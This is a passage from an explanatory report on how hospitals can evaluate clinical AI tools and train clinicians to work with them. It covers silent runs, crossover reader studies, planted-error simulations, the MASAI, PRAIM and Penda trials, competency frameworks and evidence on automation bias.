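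Silent running cannot show how clinicians will react to the output. Hospitals using it may also treat the clinicians' ordinary decisions as the correct answers. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, nobody orders more tests, so a cancer that only the AI spotted counts as a false alarm. Longer follow-up helps reveal these cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found six mammography studies that reported the AI's error rates or accuracy. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted those that appeared over the next 12 or 24 months.

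Another solution, used in the GEMINI study, is to act on the AI's flags without showing them to the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

Hidden alerts also raise an ethical problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI consultation aid at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The aid also ran in the comparison group, but clinicians there couldn't see its alerts. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain, died after a visit in which the AI had raised several red alerts. Before a silent run, a hospital should decide whether someone will review the most serious alerts, and how quickly.

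### Reader studies

A reader study measures what the AI's output does to clinicians' judgement, using stored cases. The usual design has five steps:

1. Researchers collect cases and establish the right answer for each from biopsies, follow-up or an expert panel, without using the AI.
2. Half of the readers judge the cases without the AI, and the other half judge them with it.
3. Everyone waits for several weeks, so that they forget individual cases. This is the washout period.
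4. The readers swap conditions and judge the same cases again.
5. Researchers compare each reader's two sets of answers.

The swap makes this a crossover study. If everyone started without the AI, they might do better the second time because of practice or memory, and evaluators would mistake the improvement for an effect of the AI.

Order can also affect how people grade the answers. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians in Nigeria graded care plans that health workers had written before and after AI advice. The physicians tended to grade whichever plan they saw first more harshly. For almost four weeks, a software fault always showed them the unaided plan first, which would have biased the ratings in the AI's favor. The researchers excluded those visits from the physicians' ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 to 491.

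#### Why readers and cases are both samples

Ten readers who judge 200 cases twice produce 2,000 pairs of answers, but these are not 2,000 independent results. Some readers gain more from the AI than others, and on some cases it helps nearly everyone. The hospital wants to know what would happen with other doctors and other patients, so the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. In simplified form:

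- Variance of the average gain = variance between readers ÷ number of readers + variance between cases ÷ number of cases + remaining variance ÷ (readers × cases)

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 percentage points between readers, 30 between cases and 40 for everything else. Squaring these gives variances of 36, 900 and 1,600. With 10 readers and 200 cases, the variance of the average gain is then 36/10 + 900/200 + 1,600/2,000, or 8.9, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. If the average gain is 4 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 9.8. Treating all 2,000 reader-case pairs as independent would give an interval of 1.8 to 6.2, which would wrongly suggest that the AI had clearly helped.

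Adding cases cannot make up for having too few readers. With ten readers and unlimited cases, the interval in this example would still extend 3.7 points on either side of the average.

#### The AI alone, and the cases it gets wrong

The hospital should also test the software alone on the same cases. This takes almost no extra time or money. Without this test, a hospital could easily misread a disappointing team result, as the trial by Goh and colleagues showed.

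Researchers should also report separately how clinicians performed when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 points on cases it gets right and lowers it by 40 points on cases it gets wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the average gain is 2.75 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 40). If a faulty update cuts the AI's accuracy to 80%, the same clinicians will be 4 points less accurate on average than they would be without the AI. The benefit disappears once the AI's accuracy falls below about 89%. A hospital that knows only the 2.75-point average cannot calculate the loss or the threshold. Both figures assume that clinicians keep reacting to errors in the same way, although they may grow more suspicious as errors become common.

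### Simulation with planted errors

An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors in a 200-case reader study, which is a small sample of the ways it can fail. Researchers can plant more errors by replacing the AI's output with wrong output on chosen cases. Qazi and colleagues used this method in a randomised trial of doctors trained to use AI.

The planted errors should resemble those the software makes in practice. The silent run is a good source of examples. Participants should know that the AI can be wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. Afterwards, the researchers should tell them which outputs were false, so that nobody learns something clinically incorrect from the test.

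Researchers can easily plant too many errors in the AI's advice. If half of the advice is wrong, participants soon stop trusting any of it, and the test no longer resembles work with a tool that is usually right. Researchers can avoid this by spreading the errors over more participants. For example, if 40 doctors each judge 30 cases and the AI is wrong in three of the 30, the study collects 120 responses to wrong advice while the AI is still right 90% of the time.

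Testing how a team handles isolated errors doesn't show how it would handle a lasting fault. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of written hospital cases in which systematically biased AI advice made physicians less accurate, even when the advice came with an explanation. To also test whether staff notice such a fault, researchers can plant it in consecutive simulated cases and count how many go by before someone reports it. Simulation cannot show how often the real AI will fail, or how staff will respond at the end of a night shift.

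### The first live patients and DECIDE-AI

After simulation, a hospital usually tries the tool on a small number of real patients under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones that researchers should report about this early stage.

Several items concern the users. Researchers should report who they were, how they were selected, what training they had, how much they used the AI and whether they used it as intended. They should also report when and why users departed from the AI's recommendations or changed their minds because of them, how usable the system was, and how users' performance changed with experience.

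DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report how they defined and looked for errors. The report should cover mistakes in the AI's recommendations, malfunctions of the supporting software or hardware, and mistakes by users. It should give their frequency and apparent causes, and say whether they could be corrected and how they might affect patients. It should also describe any harm. DECIDE-AI does not require researchers to plant errors. A study can follow every item and still find the tool unsafe.

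Penda's first month with the tool shows why the guideline separates these kinds of error. The AI's responses slowed sharply when many clinicians used it at once, which earlier testing had missed. Red alerts were also not reliably visible at first. In that period, an infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI had recommended giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alert. The advice was sound, so testing the AI's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

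### Randomised trials of whole workflows

A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians to a workflow by chance, which makes it the best design for finding out whether the workflow helps patients. It usually cannot show which part of the workflow made the difference, and it provides little evidence about AI failure if the AI works normally throughout. People often misread "no significant difference" as meaning that two workflows are equally good, or "non-inferior" as meaning that the new one is better.

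#### MASAI

The main outcome of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group screened with AI support and 52,872 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists.

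The researchers would accept the AI workflow if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20% (the non-inferiority margin). Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI workflow passed because the upper limit is just below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists a reduction as a key takeaway, but the same article quotes Gommers saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority.

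The evidence that the workflow finds more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Researchers fix the timing of such analyses in advance so that they cannot stop a trial when the results happen to look best.

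#### Penda Health

Penda's AI Consult reads the clinical record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal but can then ignore it. In the first study, from January to April 2025, about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had access to the tool. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (39,849 according to the abstract). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

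Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the AI rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main period, Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Visits in that group were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without AI. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

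A later and more rigorous trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, clinicians with a three-year diploma. It randomised clinicians instead of patients because clinicians could apply what they had learned from the AI to patients they treated without it. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

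The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585. Neither result is strong enough to show benefit or harm. The improvement in notes mentioned earlier included the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in them. The University of Birmingham used that secondary finding as its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

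Under-reliance on the AI seems to have been more common than over-reliance in the trial at Penda. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject it unjustified in 716.

#### Better notes or better care

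In both Penda studies, the notes were better but patients did not clearly benefit. The study in Nigeria suggests one explanation. Health workers in that study wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's advice and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later graded both plans without knowing which was which.

Abaluck and colleagues report that the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the AI helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the unaided plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors who saw only the records found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's advice, but the physicians who had examined those patients found no significant improvement.

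The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to the long-term dangers of high blood pressure. But a record can become more complete and consistent without fitting the patient any better, so a hospital that judges a tool only from notes could wrongly conclude that care has improved.

The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so their review did little to filter out bad advice. The study is a working paper without peer review, and the health workers did not treat the patients themselves.

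### Follow-up in routine care

Routine follow-up covers far more patients than most trials and shows how clinicians use a tool when its use is optional. But clinicians may use the AI more often for some kinds of patients than others, so a simple comparison of users with non-users can mislead.

PRAIM, an observational study of breast screening at 12 German sites, illustrates both points. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of women. In the AI group of 260,739, at least one of the two radiologists read the images with AI support, and in the control group of 201,079, neither did. The radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI, and they used it more often for images that it classified as normal, which made up 59% of the AI group and 53% of the control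 group.

After statistical adjustment for this and for differences between pairs of readers, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The adjusted recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The unadjusted rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4), so the reassuring result on recalls depends on the adjustment being right. To check the adjustment, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. Cancer detection differed by only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias is still possible.

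PRAIM also recorded what happened when the AI and the radiologists disagreed. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of these women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the AI had tagged as normal. Cancers that both missed would only appear later, as interval cancers.

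The raw counts are very weak evidence of over-reliance. Among images that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, where they could not see the AI's tag. With only 45 such cancers, the gap could easily be due to chance or to some other difference between the groups. In both groups, radiologists sent about 5% of these images to a consensus meeting, which suggests that those who saw the tag were still checking the images.

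A good result may not hold after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI, the older of which MASAI had used. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. MASAI used that score to allocate radiologists, so an update can also change the workflow.

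| Study | Team measure | Information about AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity, compared with two radiologists | Interval cancers include some that both the AI and the radiologists missed |
| PRAIM | Cancers found and women recalled, compared with two radiologists | Cancers found despite a "normal" tag |
| First Penda study | Errors in notes, compared with clinicians without AI | Safety reports, including three cases in which the AI failed to suggest a safer option |
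| Later Penda trial | Treatment failure and quality of notes, compared with clinicians without AI | Expert review of red alerts |
| Nigeria | Change in the same health worker's plan | Good and bad advice that health workers followed |

All five measured the gain over clinicians without AI. None had an arm in which the AI decided alone, so they could not test full complementarity. None deliberately made the AI fail or took it away from staff who had come to depend on it, so a hospital that wants to know how its teams perform when the AI stops working has to test that itself.

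### A test plan for the chest X-ray tool

Li and colleagues recommend fixing the team's rules and the analysis plan before the study starts. Azad, Krumholz and Saria add, in a commentary quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), that researchers should study a tool in the form clinicians will use. For the invented pneumothorax tool described earlier, this means doctors always record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

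The plan assumes, as before, 100 eligible X-rays and two pneumothoraces a day. The thresholds are illustrative, and a statistician should check them for a real tool.

| Stage | Method | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 12 weeks, about 8,400 X-rays. A radiologist checks every flag the same day | The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 80%, with no more than 8 flags a day | Sensitivity below 80%, or more than 12 flags a day |
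| Reader study | 12 emergency doctors, 200 X-rays, crossover with a four-week washout, and the AI alone on the same images | Sensitivity rises and the confidence interval excludes zero. Specificity falls by no more than 3 points | Sensitivity does not rise, or specificity falls by more than 6 points |
| Planted errors | 40 doctors, 30 cases each, 3 with wrong AI output | Doctors who were right at first keep their answer at least 90% of the time | They keep it less than 80% of the time |
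| Live trial | 26 weeks. Chance decides in which 13 weeks doctors see the AI's result | Doctors identify more pneumothoraces before patients leave, and the confidence interval excludes zero | They identify fewer |
| Routine use | 300 stored X-rays, rerun before every software update | Sensitivity no more than 2 points below the previous version | More than 5 points below |

The medical director signs the plan before anyone sees the data. If the result falls between pass and fail, the hospital may extend the test once, by a length fixed in advance. After that, anything short of a pass counts as a fail. At any stage with real patients, the hospital pauses the test if a wrong AI output leads a doctor to abandon a correct decision and the patient is seriously harmed.

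The department should also know what each stage can detect. The silent run would include about 168 pneumothoraces. If the tool finds 90% of them, the confidence interval runs from about 85% to 95% and the tool passes, but if it finds only 85%, it would narrowly fail. The live trial would have about 180 pneumothoraces in each group, enough to detect a rise from 85% to about 94% in the share identified, but probably not a smaller rise. A hospital that sees only one pneumothorax a week would need more than three years for the silent run alone, so it should share the testing with other hospitals that use the same software and similar X-ray machines.

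## Defining, teaching and testing clinicians' competencies

The test plan for the chest X-ray tool measures doctors as a group, so the department can't use it to decide whether a particular doctor is ready to use the tool, or what to teach one who isn't. For that, the department needs a list of competencies, meaning the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let a person do a job well. *AI Competency*, a paper on medical education, describes four steps: list the competencies, design training for them, choose suitable assessments and set pass levels. Most discussion of clinical AI has not gone beyond the first step.

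### The main frameworks

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and IBM Watson Health produced one of the first lists of AI competencies for health professionals. One of them explains in HealthITAnalytics' *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies for Health Professionals* that they had found many calls for such a list in the literature, but no list. Theirs, *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023), has six domains: basic knowledge of AI, its social and ethical implications, consultations that use AI, evaluation of AI tools, workflow, and continued learning. The workflow domain comes closest to teaming because it covers changes in roles and responsibilities. The researchers interviewed experts in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the list mostly reflects experience with older kinds of software.

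The English framework is more useful for dividing up the work. Davies, Abdulhussein and colleagues wrote the *AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability Framework* (2023) for Health Education England, which was then responsible for training NHS staff. It links each statement to one or more of five roles: users, embedders, creators, drivers and shapers. Each area has four levels of capability, according to HTN's *Health Education England publishes AI and digital capability framework* (2023).

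The section on AI, Health Education England's *6.0 Artificial Intelligence*, says users should know how to respond when an AI system fails and be able to start an alternative process. They should also keep up their clinical skills and know what to do when the AI contradicts their judgement. But the statement that names automation bias applies only to drivers and embedders, although users are most exposed to it. Another statement, which applies to all five roles, describes all health care AI as "narrow", meaning trained for one task. That description no longer fits language models that draft notes and suggest diagnoses. The NHS Digital Academy still directs staff to the 2023 framework.

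*The Digital Health Competencies in Medical Education Framework* (2025), known as DECODE, covers digital health as a whole, with AI as just one subject. It sets out for medical schools what their graduates should know (Pollard-Davey, *Imperial experts co-author new global framework for digital health education*).

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) is preparing a national set of AI competencies for students, residents and practising physicians. Its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* gives autumn 2026 as the target for the final report. The share of medical schools in the United States and Canada that include AI in their curricula rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, so many already teach the subject without an agreed national list.

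*What and when*, a newer competency list for medical students, takes language models into account. Students outnumbered professors 14 to 2 in the first three rounds of the survey behind it. Ten international experts joined for the last round and proposed one more competency and two learning objectives.

| Framework | Intended for | Method | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt and IBM Watson Health, 2023 | Health professionals | Interviews with 15 experts, then consensus among eight researchers | 6 domains, 25 subcompetencies |
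| NHS capability framework, 2023 | All health and care staff | Three workshops and a survey | 6 areas, 4 levels, 5 staff roles |
| DECODE, 2025 | Medical students | Delphi survey of 211 experts, with contributors from 79 countries | 19 competencies in 4 categories |
| *What and when*, 2026 | Medical students | Four-round Delphi survey | 7 competencies, 37 learning objectives |
| AAMC, report due autumn 2026 | Students, residents and practising physicians | Literature review, working group, modified Delphi survey and focus groups | Final list still to come |

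*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles from searches that ended in September 2023. The articles often called for technical skills and for human skills such as empathy and judgement, but the review described the competencies themselves as "minimal and ambiguous". It reports the articles' arguments without assessing whether they are sound.

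The articles disagreed about how well doctors need to understand the inner workings of AI systems. Some recommended teaching medical students core computer science, while others considered validation of the output sufficient. Davies and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scanner, which clinicians can use without being experts in physics, provided they know when to use it and how to interpret and explain the results. This position is more practical for bedside users, since teaching them how neural networks learn takes time away from teaching them about the mistakes their particular tool makes.

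*What the AI era doctor should know* (Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues, 2026) condenses 564 statements from 54 studies into 37 competencies with 170 learning objectives. One of its seven domains is critical appraisal of AI output, but none of the domain headings concerns AI failure or working without the AI. The number of objectives is also a problem, because testing each one for ten minutes would take more than 28 hours per doctor.

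### The white paper on missing safety competencies

Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical competency in the age of AI* summarises a white paper covering 445 studies and 23 competency frameworks, including the NHS framework and DECODE. The white paper's main claim is that the frameworks neglect the skills that matter most for patient safety: judging AI recommendations critically, spotting biased output, escalating problems and protecting one's own professional accountability. According to the white paper, the frameworks mostly require frontline staff to be aware of these skills rather than able to use them.

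The summary names no author and mentions no peer review, so the claim needs checking against the frameworks. The NHS framework partly supports it, since it assigns monitoring for a decline in the AI's performance and evaluating the published evidence about a tool to drivers and embedders. But its statements that users can start an alternative process when the AI fails and can maintain their skills both describe actions. A fairer criticism is that the framework phrases its standards as "I can" and "I know" statements, which a clinician can agree with without being observed in practice.

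Some of the white paper's supporting evidence is also weak. The summary cites alert override rates of 90% to 96% as evidence that overload drives uncritical acceptance of AI, but staff who override alerts are rejecting the software's output. They may well be doing so without thinking, but if the alerts were right, that would be under-reliance.

The white paper proposes a framework with three career stages and five domains: technical understanding, critical appraisal, equity, safety governance and professional identity. It aims to turn these domains into capabilities that can be assessed, which is a good goal.

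### Six behaviours a hospital can observe

AAMC's *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* recommends testing clinicians' performance in realistic scenarios as well as their knowledge. The table below applies this recommendation to the invented chest X-ray tool, except for one row that uses an AI-drafted letter. None of the frameworks sets pass standards for these tests, so every number in the table is illustrative.

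| Behaviour | Test | Illustrative pass standard |
|---|---|---|
| States the tool's operating limits | Ten X-ray requests, four of them outside the limits, such as a child or a patient with a chest drain. The doctor picks out those four | Finds all four and wrongly excludes no more than one of the others |
| Forms an independent view when required | Log of the doctor's last 50 live cases | Opened the image before answering in all 50. More than 10 "unsure" answers lead to a conversation, not a fail |
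| Checks an output against the record | An AI-drafted discharge letter with five planted errors, two of them dangerous, in the time a normal shift allows | Corrects both dangerous errors and at least two of the other three, and adds none |
| Overrides and documents | 40 stored X-rays that doctors usually read correctly, 10 of them with wrong AI output | Right on at least 8 of the 10, with a written reason for each override. Overrides correct output no more than 3 times in the other 30 |
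| Reports a suspected fault | A simulated list in which the AI suddenly flags every image | Tells the named person within five images and gives the time and case numbers |
| Works without the tool | 40 stored X-rays with the AI switched off, 20 of them with a pneumothorax | Finds at least 17 of the 20 and raises no more than 3 false alarms |

The limit on "unsure" answers is needed because any recorded answer reveals the AI's result, so a hurried doctor could click "unsure" every time just to see it. But a strict limit would push honest doctors into guessing, so a high count should only prompt a supervisor to ask why.

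The override test needs to check that doctors accept correct AI output as well as reject wrong output. If all the output in the test were wrong, a doctor who rejected everything would get full marks, and the hospital would certify someone who gets no benefit from the tool.

The number of planted errors determines how far a hospital can trust the result for one person. Suppose a competent doctor keeps a right answer against wrong advice 90% of the time, and a doctor who needs more training does so 70% of the time. Treating the cases as independent, the chances are as follows:

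| Wrong outputs in the test | Pass mark | Competent doctors who fail | Doctors needing training who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |

The three planted errors per doctor in the earlier test plan are therefore enough to measure a group of 40 but far too few to judge one doctor. A test with ten errors rarely fails a competent doctor but passes more than a third of those who need help. Twenty errors are better, but the doctor would have to read 200 images to keep the AI right 90% of the time, as in the group test. In the 40-image test, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, which may make doctors more wary and inflate their scores. A department could use this test to find doctors who need coaching and repeat it with new images before drawing conclusions about anyone.

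### Users, supervisors and system owners

All six behaviours apply to the bedside user, here the emergency doctor. A user does not need to calculate a change in sensitivity over six months and would not have the data to do so.

Supervisors are responsible for other people's use of the tool as well as their own. They should be able to find out what a trainee thought before seeing the AI's output, explain when an override was reasonable even if it turned out wrong, and suspend the tool's use across the unit. A hospital could test this by showing a supervisor a recorded case discussion in which the trainee has adopted a wrong AI answer. To pass, the supervisor might, for example, have to establish the trainee's own reasoning, identify the missing evidence and decide what should happen to the patient. Teaching with AI takes more than being able to use it, and *CGEA Artificial Intelligence Framework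 for Educators* (Pylman, Lowry and colleagues, 2025) offers a separate framework for medical educators.

The system owner is responsible for the tool as a service. In the invented specification, this is the head of imaging. The role covers most of what the NHS framework assigns to drivers and embedders, including evaluation and monitoring. The owner should know which software version is running, what changed in the last update and whom to tell about a fault. One test is to announce an imaginary fault that began last Tuesday at noon and ask the owner to list the patients whose images the AI has processed since then. To pass, the owner might have to produce a complete list within an hour and a message that staff on the next shift can understand.

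In a small hospital, one person may hold two or all three of these roles. That person should take each test separately, since a good radiologist may not know how to retrieve the log.

### Teaching trainees who use AI

Trainees will use AI before they have mastered the work it helps with. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, distinguishes three kinds of harm to their skills. Deskilling is losing a skill, never-skilling is failing to acquire it, and mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct. Giving rote tasks to the AI can free a trainee's attention for harder ones, but giving it the clinical reasoning removes practice the trainee needs. The review cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from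 a language model.

They want clinicians to develop adaptive practice, the ability to move between efficient routine and slower problem solving depending on how familiar the case is and how certain the answer is. Their teaching method, DEFT-AI, is a short conversation between supervisor and trainee. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. Hill's slides in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* describe the steps, and the following invented case illustrates them.

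A trainee sees a breathless patient, asks a chatbot for help and proposes pneumonia.

1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the trainee thought was wrong, what they typed into the chatbot and what it answered. It turns out that the trainee left out the patient's recent long flight.
2. **Evidence.** The supervisor asks what supports pneumonia and what counts against it, and whether the trainee opened the sources the chatbot cited. The patient has no fever and a clear chest X-ray.
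3. **Feedback.** The trainee works out where their own reasoning and the AI's diverged, and which was better. They had briefly considered a clot in the lung but dropped the idea when the chatbot didn't mention it.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor covers the medical point, how to assess the risk of a clot, and the AI point, that the chatbot could not weigh a fact it never received.
5. **AI recommendation.** They agree how the trainee should use the chatbot next time, for example only after writing down three possible diagnoses.

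The last step can also include choosing how to work with the AI. Medical Brief reports that Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish "centaur" from "cyborg" use. Broadly, a centaur divides tasks with the AI, while a cyborg works with it throughout. For example, a trainee who takes the history and makes the diagnosis alone, then has the AI draft the letter, is a centaur.

DEFT-AI is cheap, needs no new software and fits into an ordinary ward round. Specialist societies and universities have begun to promote it. AAAAI (2026), the American allergy and immunology academy, recommends it to doctors who supervise fellows, and UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents it as a way to supervise both trainees' thinking and their use of AI. DEFT-AI is based on a synthesis of more than 70 earlier publications, so its popularity isn't evidence that trainees taught with it catch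 more AI errors.

The method also has a practical weakness, because trainees have usually read the AI's answer by the time the supervisor asks for their own reasoning, and they may misremember what they thought before. Having trainees write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, at least for a sample of cases, would fix this. Supervisors also can't discuss AI use they don't know about. Hill warns that residents whose supervisors never show how they use AI will use it "badly — and privately".

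### Whether training protects clinicians from wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

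All 44 physicians had the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary resources. The six recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, but the researchers had planted errors in three of them for the other 22. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

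| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups received unaltered advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the other three, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the reported figure. On the same assumption, the unadjusted results suggest that physicians given wrong advice chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

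Wrong AI advice can therefore still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course, even when consulting the AI is voluntary. Everyone in the trial took the course, so the trial does not show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 30. The loss on a ward could also be quite different, because the trial used written cases and the AI's errors were much more frequent than a hospital would tolerate.

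The physicians may have been reacting to wrong information in general, rather than to anything particular to AI. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also find it hard to set aside. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook. If so, "automation bias" is too specific a name for what happened, and hospitals should teach doctors to question diagnoses from any source. The finding would still be just as important for patients, because a faulty AI update can give the same wrong advice to every doctor in the hospital, more people than would ask a mistaken colleague.

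Other studies are more encouraging, but they support training only indirectly. In the trial mentioned earlier, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a chatbot to physicians, some of whom had never used one. Physicians with the chatbot scored only 2 percentage points higher than those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference could be due to chance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* contrasts this result with later work suggesting larger benefits when clinicians also receive AI-literacy training or when the software supports a collaborative workflow. According to Strong and colleagues, the benefits of human-AI teams likewise depended on training, as well as a suitable task, a good fit with the workflow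 and well-calibrated trust.

Comparing trials can't isolate the effect of training, because the cases, models and physicians also differ. Training may also improve performance when the AI is right without helping when it is wrong. A doctor who has learned to write better prompts gets better answers and has good reason to trust them more. That would explain how a course could raise average scores while its graduates still did worse in the Qazi trial.

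Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. The weakest students gained most. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did, so they could apparently tell that it had influenced them but not whether it had helped.

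Every student heard the lecture, so the study can't show what the lecture contributed. It does suggest that clinicians need to learn the correct answer after such an exercise, because a student who changes a right diagnosis to a wrong one and never finds out has practised the mistake. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion afterwards. It also follows that a hospital shouldn't accept clinicians' own ratings of how well they handle AI in place of a test.

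Changing what physicians see on screen may help when a course is not enough. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial by Qazi's group, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a percentage and a traffic light showing how reliable the advice was for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

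The case ratings came from three other language models, so these physicians had extra information as well as a reminder to be careful. Other models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors the models would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake, the light could be green beside wrong advice. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect.

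To find out whether a course protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either correct or partly wrong advice. The protective effect is how much more the wrong advice lowers untrained physicians' scores than trained physicians' scores. For example, if untrained physicians lost 24 points and trained ones lost 14, the course would have prevented a 10-point loss. The Qazi trial included only the two trained groups. If scores varied as much as they did there, a four-group trial of about 120 physicians would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

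Few departments have 120 physicians, but a smaller one can still train its doctors in two groups. It could randomly choose which half takes the course first, then give all of them the same test with planted errors before the second half begins.

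## Keeping unaided skill and practising for AI failure

When a hospital switches off a faulty AI tool, its clinicians have to do the whole task themselves, so any fallback plan depends on their unaided skill. Researchers have only begun to measure whether regular use of AI makes clinicians worse at a task without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

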